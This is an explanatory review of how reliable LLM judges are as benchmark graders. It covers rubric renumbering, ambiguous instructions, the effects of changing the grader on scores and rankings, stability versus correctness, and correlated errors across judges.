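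Stronger judges still have trouble with single criteria. *RubricEval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 struggled with the harder cases in instruction following, and that explicit reasoning made judges more accurate.

### Renumbering the scale

The most systematic test of whether judges follow a stated rubric comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* They changed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels and left the descriptions alone. If 5 meant "excellent" in the original, 1 meant "excellent" in the reversed version. A judge that follows the descriptions should now give an excellent response a 1. To compare the two, they converted each reversed score *s* back to the original scale:

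converted score = (lowest score + highest score) − *s*

On a five-point scale this is 6 − *s*, so a reversed 1 becomes a 5.

Judges do not always repeat their own scores even when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric a second time. Their measure, the reversal deficit, subtracts the agreement after reversal from the agreement between the two ordinary runs:

deficit = agreement on repetition − agreement after reversal

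On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time but gave the equivalent score only 80.8% of the time after the reversal, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 gave the equivalent score 81.9% of the time after the reversal, but it repeated its own score only 86.2% of the time, so its drop was about 4 points. Without the repeated run, the two judges would have looked about equally affected.

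Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks, for a total of 35 judge-benchmark pairs. The deficit was zero for GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench and positive in the other 34 pairs. It exceeded their tolerance of 2 points in 30 pairs, and in 25 of those the confidence interval also lay entirely above zero. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had larger deficits than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks, so using a larger model did not guarantee a smaller deficit.

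The reversed rubric was unambiguous, so this is good evidence that judges can depart from a definition they are given. The cause is less certain. The judge may correctly identify an excellent response but then give it a high score because high numbers usually mean good results. This would be an error in applying the rubric rather than a different interpretation of it.

The experiment also covered only numbered scales, and Kim and colleagues say that yes/no verdicts need separate research. A judge might conceivably make a similar mistake when "no" is the passing answer, as in the MultiChallenge question about nuts in dessert recipes.

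On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which they could check against the source article, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that an external reference steadies the judge's scoring, but safety was badly affected on another benchmark even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

Scoring in both directions and averaging the results improved item-level agreement with people in 13 of 14 cases on the two benchmarks with graded human ratings. The improvement was usually small, and the method doubled the amount of scoring. Averaging reduces the effect of the numbering, but it doesn't make the judge follow the rubric any better in either direction.

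### Ambiguity collapse

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) make a broader criticism of how models settle meanings. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model reduces a term with several legitimate interpretations to a single one, bypassing the ways people normally argue over and justify a meaning.

Their argument starts from the premise that some terms have several legitimate readings. They include vague terms as well as ambiguous ones, but exclude words with one clearly correct sense in context. Their example from grading is a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. It relies on phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which political traditions understand differently. This premise is hard to dispute, although disagreement between judges is only partial evidence for it, because judges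 also make mistakes.

The judge picks one of these readings without indicating that others were possible. A bare "no" on the bus summary looks the same whether the judge considered the alternatives or never noticed them. A written explanation might reveal which reading the judge used, but Chehbouni and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed on judges' explanations had not tested whether those explanations reflected the real basis for the verdict.

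The last premise is that models are cheap to run and always available, so one system's choice can recur across a vast number of cases. Courts and committees also settle meanings, but usually through recognisable procedures, and other people can challenge the result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that a model's output can settle a contested question without any identifiable person having decided it. They accept that models often have to pick a reading to be useful, and object only where the choice causes one of the harms they describe, such as presenting a value judgement as a neutral result. They support this part of the argument with examples and do not measure how often the harms occur.

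For most benchmark items, the consequences are smaller. Whether the bus summary's opening line counts is not a political question, and the item's author could settle it in a minute. The argument still applies to such items in one respect, because the published score depends on a decision by the judge that the author may not know about. The broader criticism also applies to criteria such as "unbiased" or "harmful".

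#### Is a fixed reading good enough?

Using one fixed reading of an instruction treats every tested model alike, an advantage that LLM judges share with code checkers. But the reading is fixed only for one judge model under one prompt. He, Nadeem and colleagues showed that replacing the judge can change the default reading. Renumbering the rubric can also change the score.

Even a perfectly stable reading would not answer the objection. He, Nadeem and colleagues treat disagreement between judges as a problem to reduce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that if all the judges had agreed on what benefits humanity, the choice between readings would still exist but be harder to see, and the agreement would wrongly suggest that only one reading was possible. The bus item shows a more practical problem, since a judge that always counts the whole response will always fail a model that applies the limit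 to each bullet, and running more items with the same wording will not cancel the error. The reply works if the tested model knows the reading in advance, for example because the instruction states it.

#### Can definitions solve it?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues agree that definitions, the obvious remedy, can resolve ambiguity in the narrow sense, but they add that vagueness may remain. A policy can define harmful content clearly and still leave cases where it's uncertain whether the content is harmful enough to remove. For the bus item, "under 50 words in total, including any opening line" leaves almost no room for disagreement.

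Whether judges follow added guidance is a separate matter, and He, Nadeem and colleagues tested it on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. They told all five judges to use the same interpretive strategy, choosing from 12 based on legal practice, and measured disagreement by entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of judges giving each verdict. Entropy is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 for a four-to-one split and about 0.97 for three to two. For every rule, average entropy was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy. Many strategies lowered it for a rule about minimising assumptions about the user, but only a few did for the rule about humanity's benefit. Lower entropy shows only that the judges agreed more with one another, and they could all have adopted a reading that the user never intended.

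Guidance therefore does influence judges, which seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that definitions made little difference. The results may differ partly because GPT-3.5 was already dated in 2024 and partly because the kinds of guidance differ. A longer definition of "fluency" mostly elaborates a word the judge already knows, whereas an instruction to read a rule narrowly can eliminate a possible reading. The MultiChallenge results fit this explanation, since specific questions worked far better than a general description. A benchmark author who wants to ensure a particular reading should therefore name the disputed case, such as the opening line, in both the instruction and the rubric.

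## How different readings change scores and rankings

One ambiguous item, like the bus summary, hardly affects a benchmark's score, but dozens can change it by several points and even reverse the ranking of two models. The effect depends on how many items are ambiguous and how often each model's interpretation happens to match the judge's.

### A simple model

Suppose a share q of a benchmark's items is ambiguous. A model satisfies its own reading of an instruction with probability c, its success rate, whichever reading that is. On an ambiguous item, its reading matches the judge's with probability a.

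On a clear item, the model passes with probability c. On an ambiguous one, it has to take the judge's reading and then succeed at it, which has probability a × c. The expected score is therefore

score = (1 − q)c + qac = c[(1 − q) + qa]

This assumes that the judge sticks to one reading of each item and applies it without mistakes. It also assumes that the model is equally good at every reading, does as well on ambiguous items as on clear ones, and always fails when its reading differs from the judge's.

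For example, model X might have c = 0.80 and a = 0.8, while model Y has c = 0.85 and a = 0.3. Y is better at doing what it thinks the instruction means, but it shares the judge's reading much less often.

| Share of ambiguous items | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 78.4% | 79.1% |
| 20% | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| 20%, judge takes the other reading | 67.2% | 79.9% |

The scores are equal when 0.80 − 0.16q = 0.85 − 0.595q, which gives q = 0.05/0.435, or about 11.5%. On a benchmark of 200 items, 23 ambiguous ones are enough to put X ahead. The last row assumes that each ambiguous item has exactly two readings. If the judge switches to the other reading, X's a falls to 0.2 and Y's rises to 0.7, so Y leads by almost 13 points on the same responses.

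X may deserve its lead if nearly all users share the judge's reading. Working out what a user means is part of following instructions, so a high value of a reflects real skill in that case. When both readings are reasonable, this argument for X's lead fails because a measures only whether the model and the judge happen to agree.

The harshest assumption is that a response written for another reading always fails. Three 12-word bullets pass the bus item however the model understood the word limit. Let r be the chance that a response written for a different reading passes under the judge's. Then

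score = (1 − q)c + q[ac + (1 − a)r] = c − q(1 − a)(c − r)

Ambiguity does not lower a model's score if r equals c. With r = 0.40 for both models and 20% of items ambiguous, X scores 78.4% and Y 78.7%, so Y is narrowly ahead again. At that value of r, X overtakes Y only when more than about 21% of items are ambiguous. If r is above 0.77, Y stays ahead however many items are ambiguous.

The value of r also depends on which reading the judge takes. A summary of under 50 words in total necessarily has fewer than 50 words in each bullet, so a model that aims for the stricter limit is not penalized by a judge that applies the looser one. It may even score higher than under a strict judge, because a 55-word summary that misses the stricter limit will normally still pass. A model that aims for the looser limit may fail under a strict judge. A judge that prefers loose readings will therefore tend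 to raise every model's score, though not by the same amount.

*LHAW* (2026) provides some evidence on how real models compare with these assumptions. It removed information from tasks for AI agents. Four models had passed all 30 tasks in their complete form, but their pass rates ranged from 53% to 77% on "divergent" variants, where the missing information did only moderate harm. All four had a success rate near 1 on the complete tasks, so the spread probably reflects how often each guessed the intended version. But there were only 30 variants, each model had three attempts, and missing information is not quite the same as ambiguity.

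A model is probably not equally good at every reading. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) reports that accuracy on the same query varied with the interpretation the user had in mind. The variation was considerable on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and much smaller on nvBench2.0, a set of chart requests. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gives an example where the wrong reading earned partial credit. A data-science agent had to predict which requests for free pizza would succeed, but the prompt no longer named the scoring metric. The agent tailored its answer to accuracy, while the scoring used the ranking of predicted probabilities, and the score fell from 0.589 to 0.340.

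### Bias and noise

Any benchmark score contains some noise, because a different sample of items would have given a slightly different result. For a score p on n independent items, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way. Ambiguity that favours one model adds a bias, an error that points the same way in every sample. Treating the two models' errors as independent, X's lead over Y with 20% ambiguous items looks like this:

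| Number of items | X's lead in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 200 | 3.7 ± 8.5 |
| 2,000 | 3.7 ± 2.7 |
| 20,000 | 3.7 ± 0.8 |

Without the ambiguous items, Y would lead by 5 points. With 200 items, the result is inconclusive, and a careful evaluator would not rank the two models. With 2,000 items of the same kind, X's lead is statistically significant, so the larger benchmark gives stronger evidence for the wrong ranking.

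Repeated votes from the same judge don't help much. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had Qwen3 judges vote several times on each comparison. Each judge's errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 across votes, so the extra votes mostly repeated the same mistakes.

The bias cancels out of a comparison when both models lose the same number of points, which in the simple formula means c(1 − a) is the same for both. If only a is the same, their scores shrink by the same factor. With a = 0.5, X scores 72.0% and Y scores 76.5%, so the order is right but the gap is slightly too small.

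Adding items can also help if the new ones are ambiguous in different ways. If the judge uses X's usual reading on half of the ambiguous items and Y's on the other half, each model's a averages 0.5 and Y leads. This works only if the judge's readings are unrelated to the models' usual readings. A judge that always reads instructions literally will keep favoring a model that does the same, however varied the items are.

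Han and Kim (2026) give a real example of the difference between bias and noise in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They had five judges vote on the same 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. For 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, they checked how many verdicts each judge needed to reproduce that preference in at least 95% of random samples.

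Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas human votes needed 50 or more for eight pairs. For GPT-6 Luna, samples of up to 100 verdicts were not enough for 16 pairs. Some of those pairs may have been too close for Luna to settle. But on seven pairs, its verdicts gave a statistically significant result opposite to the human one, and more verdicts would only have made that result look firmer. The votes record preferences, so Luna's verdicts may differ from them for reasons unrelated to ambiguous wording.

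### The GPT-4.1 announcement

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported MultiChallenge scores that shifted when the grader changed from GPT-4o, the benchmark's default at the time, to o3-mini, a reasoning model.

| Model | GPT-4o as grader | o3-mini as grader | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (high) | 44.9% | 52.9% | 8.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.8% | 50.1% | 6.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.9% | 50.2% | 10.3 |
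| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 46.2% | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.8% | 42.2% | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 39.9% | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3% | 25.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0% | 31.1% | 16.1 |

Every model's score rose, and the ranking changed in two places. o3-mini passed GPT-4.5 by 0.1 points, which hardly matters. The more serious change is that GPT-4.1 nano went from 5.3 points behind GPT-4o mini to 5.5 points ahead. The choice of grader also affects OpenAI's main claim from this benchmark, that GPT-4.1 improved on GPT-4o by 10.5 points. With o3-mini as the grader, the improvement is 6.3 points.

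OpenAI said in a footnote that GPT-4o "frequently mis-scores model responses" and that o3-mini was significantly more accurate on the samples OpenAI had inspected. It published both sets of scores to stay consistent with the public leaderboard. In the footnote, OpenAI doesn't give the number of samples or the kinds of mistakes it found.

This is surprising, because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores were within 1.6 points of the human scores for each of the six models in their main test, and ranked the models in the same order. The two graders' scores for GPT-4.1 nano differ by 16.1 points, so they cannot both be that close to human scores. If they graded the same responses, they must have disagreed on at least 16.1% of them, averaged over the benchmark's categories, and at least one grader would disagree with any human standard on 8% or more. A judge's agreement with people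 on one set of models therefore appears to be weak evidence of how it will grade other models.

#### Ambiguity or error?

The table can't show whether the two graders read the questions differently or one of them made more mistakes. Every score would rise if o3-mini read the questions more loosely, but also if it wrongly failed fewer answers or wrongly passed more.

The reversal does rule out one simple explanation. Suppose that a grader wrongly fails a share e of good responses and wrongly passes a share f of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. A model whose true pass rate is p would then be expected to score

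p(1 − e) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − e − f)

As long as e and f add up to less than 1, this rises with p, so two graders of this kind would rank the models the same way, apart from noise. With only 273 items, noise may explain part of the reversal, but probably not the whole difference between a gain of 16.1 points and one of 5.3. Something about GPT-4.1 nano's responses probably made the two graders disagree more than they did on GPT-4o mini's. The cause could be how nano interpreted the requests, or just the formatting or length of its responses. To find out, someone would have to read the disputed responses and check whether each verdict was defensible under some reasonable reading.

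Both graders also appear in the table as scored models, and there is evidence that judges favour their own output. o3-mini gained 10.3 points under its own grading, compared with an average of 8.9 for the other seven models. The difference is small, and two models gained more than o3-mini did. GPT-4o scored 12.1 points lower under its own grading than under o3-mini's, but it graded every model more strictly than o3-mini did. The table is therefore inconclusive about self-preference. A third grader from another company would have helped, because all eight models, including both graders, are OpenAI's.

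#### The later change of judge

Scale changed the judge again in February 2026, to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gupta and Siegel report that agreement with human raters improved by more than 5 percentage points over the previous set-up. Scale also revised 54 items at the same time, partly to make them less ambiguous, so the published scores don't show how much each change contributed.

On the leaderboard for the benchmark by Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, GPT-4.1 now scores 39.43%, close to its score with GPT-4o as the grader and well below its score with o3-mini. The leaderboard gives this score a 95% interval of ±0.94 points and uses such intervals to decide which models rank above others. The interval is too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of items, which would add about ±6 points on a test of this size. It also doesn't cover the choice of judge, and OpenAI's change of grader moved GPT-4.1's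 score by 7.9 points.

### The same responses under several judges

In more recent experiments, only the judge changes. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same saved responses from 14 models. Each of the 1,471 tasks had a rubric of yes/no criteria, and a response had to meet every criterion to pass. The gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across the three judges averaged 7.1 points and reached 8.7. Claude was the most lenient judge for 12 of the models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13.

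Any two judges agreed on 94 to 96% of the criteria. The remaining disagreements could still shift scores a lot under all-or-nothing scoring, because tasks average 6.8 criteria each and failing any one of them fails the task. Some of the agreement was due to chance, since each judge passed about 90% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.53 and 0.64 on the criteria that only a judge could decide.

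The rankings barely changed. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was at least 0.97 for every pair of judges. Xu and colleagues conclude that judged scores are useful for comparing models under one judge but mean little on their own. The 14 models' scores ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%, and the conclusion is reasonable for models that are far apart but less reassuring for close competitors. Claude placed Claude Sonnet 4.6 second, above both Gemini models, while the other two judges placed it fourth. The two rankings in the GPT-4.1 announcement have a Spearman correlation of about 0.95, but the order of the two lowest-scoring models is reversed.

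In Han and Kim's study, the ranking of nine systems depended on which model judged them. Han and Kim compared each judge's ranking with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Of the 36 pairs, Haiku and Flash-Lite each disagreed with the human ranking on two (tau = 0.89), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each on six (0.67), and Luna on 15 (0.17). The median tau was 0.67, although Han and Kim had predicted it would exceed 0.8.

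The contrast with ComplexIF probably arises partly because Han and Kim's judges picked the better response without a list of criteria, so each could apply its own standard. But the studies also differ in that Han and Kim compared judges with people instead of with each other, and based their human ranking on individual users' votes, which don't establish which answers were correct.

*Omni-Persona* (2026) tests how well models personalise their answers. Changing the judge affected the absolute scores more than the main ranking, but a ranking based only on answerable questions was more sensitive to the change. The main ranking may have been steadier because code continued to score the unanswerable questions.

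A judge's scores can also change when its developer releases a new version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three effects. The first is a uniform shift in scores, which doesn't change the ranking and which evaluators can correct by recalibrating. The second is a change in ranking, which recalibration can't correct because two proposals with the same old score can now have different ones. The third is a loss of resolution, which means the judge's scores no longer separate good work from bad.

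The new Qwen version differed mainly in being more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selected top 30% changed. Giving the old and new versions of the Qwen and Gemma judges identical facts about each proposal hardly narrowed the gap between versions, so a difference in knowledge was not the main cause. A judge that reads a criterion differently would most naturally change the ranking, since some proposals would gain and others would lose.

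### Changing the rubric instead of the judge

Swapping judges changes both how the rubric is read and how often the judges make errors, so a cleaner test of ambiguity keeps the same judges and responses and changes the rubric's wording. Han and Kim (2026) did this with five judges and three datasets in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They identified the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had a language model rewrite them more clearly, without using any human ratings.

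On SummEval, the set of news summaries, rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for several raters. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect, which suggests that the contested clauses had been unclear. But the judges' agreement with the human experts did not improve. A plausible explanation is that the rewriting model picked one reading with no information about which one the experts had used. On the other two datasets, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with the experts improved enough to meet the criteria that Han and Kim had set beforehand.

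*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a small study of student exams, best separates the causes of disagreement between judges. A second judge regraded the transcripts of 40 chat-based exams and gave exactly the original grade in only 35% of cases. The second judge was a different model, and it graded each transcript as a whole, while the original judge had built up its grade turn by turn. Repeating the regrading with the original model showed that the procedure had caused the difference. Calculating the final grades consistently halved the disagreement. The rest came from how strictly each grader credited "unprompted" knowledge, which is a difference in how they read the rubric.

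Judges can agree on every criterion and still have no basis for choosing a winner if the rubric doesn't say how to combine the criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers to a question about getting to campus. The first names two travel options and mentions the cost, which meets two of the four criteria. The second recommends a single option in at most 12 words, which meets the other two. The rubric allows either pair of criteria to carry 70% of the weight, so the first answer can win by 0.70 to 0.30 or lose by the same margin.

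Pan and colleagues then gave 1,345 conflicts of this kind to six open-weight judges without extended reasoning. The judges received the correct result for each criterion and an explicit instruction to call such cases undetermined, but they still picked a winner in 9 to 81% of cases, depending on the judge. With reasoning switched on, a partly different set of judges broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. The failure to follow explicit rules can therefore largely be fixed, but reasoning can't supply a weighting that the rubric leaves out.

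The effect of an ambiguous item also depends on the size of its category, because the average score in the MultiChallenge paper gives its four categories equal weight. Each of the 41 conversations about editing the right version of a document is worth about 0.6 points, while each of the 113 that test memory for user information is worth about 0.2. Ten ambiguous items could therefore change a model's score by about 6 points in the first category and about 2 in the second.

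## Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

A dummy model that answers every IFEval prompt with "AAA" scores 17.55 every time, because code does the grading. Zhou and Shbita found that the points came mainly from formatting constraints, such as those on length, letter frequency and keywords. For example, "AAA" satisfies a ban on commas because it contains none. Each verdict is correct under the code's rules, even though the model has not done what any user asked.

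Repeatable verdicts and agreement with other judges are common reasons to trust an LLM judge, but they support that trust only if wrong verdicts would differ from run to run or from judge to judge. Careless slips usually do, but a misreading of the instructions may not. In the bus-summary item, a judge that counts the opening line will answer "no" on the 50-word limit every time, and so will any other judge that counts it, even if the item's author meant the limit to apply only to the bullets.

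### The same verdict every time

Suppose a judge gives the right answer to a particular yes/no question with probability p, independently on each run. The chance that two runs agree is

p² + (1 − p)²

If a judge chooses between two verdicts, two independent runs on the same question will agree about 99% of the time when the judge has a 99.5% chance of being right, and also when it has a 0.5% chance. High agreement between runs therefore means that the judge is nearly always right or nearly always wrong about that question, and the agreement rate can't show which.

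Total scores can also make agreement between runs look higher than it is. Zhou and Shbita reported shifts of up to about two percentage points between runs on ComplexBench. On a benchmark of 200 yes/no items, a shift of that size could come from four changed verdicts, or from 24 if 14 changed in one direction and ten in the other. An evaluator has to compare the verdicts one by one to know how many changed.

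*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) made that comparison and also checked whether judges gave the same reasons each time. The study used two workplace applications, one that drafts performance reviews and one that writes "career vision statements". Four models wrote a total of 320 texts, then judged every text 90 times against yes/no criteria, with the randomness setting at zero.

Verdicts agreed at least 99.3% of the time on average, for objective and subjective criteria alike. To compare the reasons, Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each written justification (a number, a quotation or a claim) and grouped equivalent ones. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group:

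| Criterion | Type | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | objective | 19.4% |
| Vision statement keeps to its word limit | objective | 29.8% |
| Vision statement feels action-oriented | subjective | 35.2% |
| Review has exactly the required data fields | objective | 71.9% |
| Headline is a punchy slogan | subjective | 83.3% |
| Review includes at least two project examples | objective | 95.9% |

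A judge checking whether a text is under 200 words might count 185 in one run and 192 in the next, and answer "yes" both times. At least one count is wrong, but the verdict may well be right. A judge can also support a subjective verdict with different but equally good evidence, such as by quoting "transform" in one run and "lead" in another. Shergadwala suggests that judges invent numbers to support a verdict they have already reached. The experiment did not test this, and judges had to give their justification before their answer.

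Subjective verdicts were even more stable than objective ones. For the vision statements, the overall score varied nearly 50 times as much between runs on the objective criteria as on the subjective ones. Shergadwala raises the possibility that the judges defaulted to "yes" on vague criteria, which would make their verdicts consistent. This is a more likely explanation than judges being better at assessing empathy than at checking for a pronoun.

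For the bus summary, the justifications would be more informative than the verdicts. If a judge reported 51 words in some runs and 44 in others, a person reading the justifications would notice that it had counted two different things. They could not tell from the stability figure alone whether the judge had read the instruction a second way or counted poorly. A judge that reported 51 words and answered "no" in all 90 runs would score 100% on both measures.

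### Errors that repeat

In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) measured judges' correctness and consistency separately for each constraint. They collected 141 instructions with 653 constraints, had a small model respond to each instruction, and had people label every constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". One instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree." A judge should accept the grammar and the number of sentences but reject the use of "e".

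Correctness is the share of constraints on which the judge's label matched the human label. Lee and colleagues measured inconsistency in three ways. First, they ran each judge five times with random sampling and counted the constraints whose label changed at least once. Second, they turned the randomness off and changed the layout of the judge's prompt, for example by listing the constraints in a different order. Third, they paraphrased or rearranged the response in ways that, according to human checkers, left every label unchanged.

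| Judge | Correct | Macro-F1 | Changed in five runs | Changed with prompt layout | Changed with response wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 82.2% | 0.59 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 84.8% | 0.60 | 14.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
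| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 85.3% | 0.53 | 24.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Always answers "yes" (calculated) | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows a hypothetical judge that always answers "yes" without reading the response. Its scores follow from the human labels, 555 of which were "yes". This judge would be perfectly consistent and correct more often than either Claude model, but it would never find a violation. It would score poorly on macro-F1, which gives the rare "no" and "partial" labels as much weight as the common "yes".

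Among the real judges, being more consistent didn't mean being more accurate. Turning on reasoning made Haiku slightly more accurate but almost five times as likely to change a label between runs. Without reasoning, it was the most consistent judge in the study, changing only 2.9% of its labels, but 17.8% of all its labels were wrong. If Haiku's answers with the randomness turned off match the ones it kept repeating, at least five-sixths of its errors were on constraints where it gave the same label in all five runs, so repeating the grading would have exposed very few of them.

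These tests would probably miss the ambiguity in the bus item. The prompt variants reorder and reformat the criteria without rewording them, so the "it" in "Is it under 50 words?" would stay unclear in every variant. If a judge took the other reading, its correctness score would fall just as it would for an ordinary mistake. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints may have several reasonable interpretations, even though their annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88 on a shared sample).

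### Controlled changes to the response

The *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool from the research institute RAND, tests any judge and rubric by rewriting responses in controlled ways. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) introduced the tool in a paper of the same name and tried it on four judges. Some changes should not affect the verdict, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase, or a longer version with the same content. The "label flip" rewrites the response so that it clearly breaks the rubric, which should reverse the verdict, so a judge that always answers "yes" would fail that test.

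The figures below are averages over the four judges. FORTRESS and HarmBench are safety benchmarks with yes/no verdicts, and PERSUADE consists of student essays graded from 1 to 6.

| Benchmark | Three layout changes | Paraphrase | Label flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 73–83% | 58% | 50% |
| HarmBench | 50–62% | 72% | 63% |
| PERSUADE | 35–53% | 60% | not run |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout affects judges more than wording does, although the FORTRESS results show the opposite. The samples were small, with ten items from each of these benchmarks. The percentages also measure how often a verdict matched the expected label, so a judge that was wrong about the original response and kept its verdict would look unstable. The label-flip results are the most worrying, because a judge that misses half of the deliberate violations on FORTRESS is unlikely to notice subtler ones.

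Dev and colleagues describe the harness as a way to find unreliable grading caused by "ambiguities or nuances in the content being graded". Its tests change the response but never the reading of the instruction. In one test, a flipped version of the bus summary might have three 60-word bullets, which break the limit on every reading. Another test adds blank lines, which don't change the word count. A judge that counts the opening line could pass both tests.

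An evaluator could learn more from a pair of responses that differ only in the disputed detail, such as the same 44 words of bullets with and without the opening line. If the verdict changed from "no" to "yes", the judge must have counted the line. The evaluator would then know which reading the judge used, but not whether the author intended it.

### When other judges agree

A second judge is a better check than a second run, but how much better depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is right on 80% of yes/no verdicts. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%. If their errors have correlation φ, both probabilities rise by 0.16φ. At φ = 0.39, an agreed verdict is right only 87% of the time. At φ = 1, it is right 80% of the time, the same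 as a single judge's verdict.

The value 0.39 is the average that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured between nine judges from seven model families. The judges labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people. Kohli converted the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

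effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation of φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous labels were wrong. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

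Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues also found that judges sharing a prompt did not make independent errors, even when they came from different model families.

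Some of the errors Kohli reports were reasonable readings of sentences that people often disagreed about, but a judge that took the minority reading was counted as mistaken. In the bus example, several judges could share one such reading and appear to confirm each other. Shared readings can't fully explain why the nine judges make the same errors, though, because they still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

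*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports the same pattern in grading with rubrics. On all seven of its datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. The clearest example is essays by language learners. The judges' average weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.38 with each other and 0.18 with the human labels, while individual human raters reached 0.50 against the rest of their panel. People gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, but none of the five judges in the main comparison did so in more than about 4%.

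The study also examined the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. The raters may have followed conventions that the judges' criteria did not mention, or all the judges may have read the criteria too literally. The data can't distinguish these explanations from others, such as similar training. If the raters did follow unmentioned conventions, adding judges would only produce more agreement based on incomplete criteria.

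Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to grade other models' answers. The judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself. It also underrated more accurate models. A shared misreading of an instruction would probably have a similar effect.

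### Verdicts that don't follow from the rubric

A judge can give stable overall scores without basing them on the criteria in its rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Judges compared pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict each overall verdict *o* from the five criterion scores *f*:

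o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error

A second version of the analysis also used squares and products of the scores. R² is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the better version explains. The criteria left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. The criteria were also hard to tell apart in practice, since the scores for most pairs of them had rank correlations above 0.93.

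Some of the unexplained part is legitimate. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered in the domain, so safety could reasonably count for more in a medical answer than in a poem. A regression with one set of weights treats such adjustments as unexplained. But these adjustments are unlikely to account for 90%, and a user who read the rubric would have little idea what DeepSeek's verdicts were based on.

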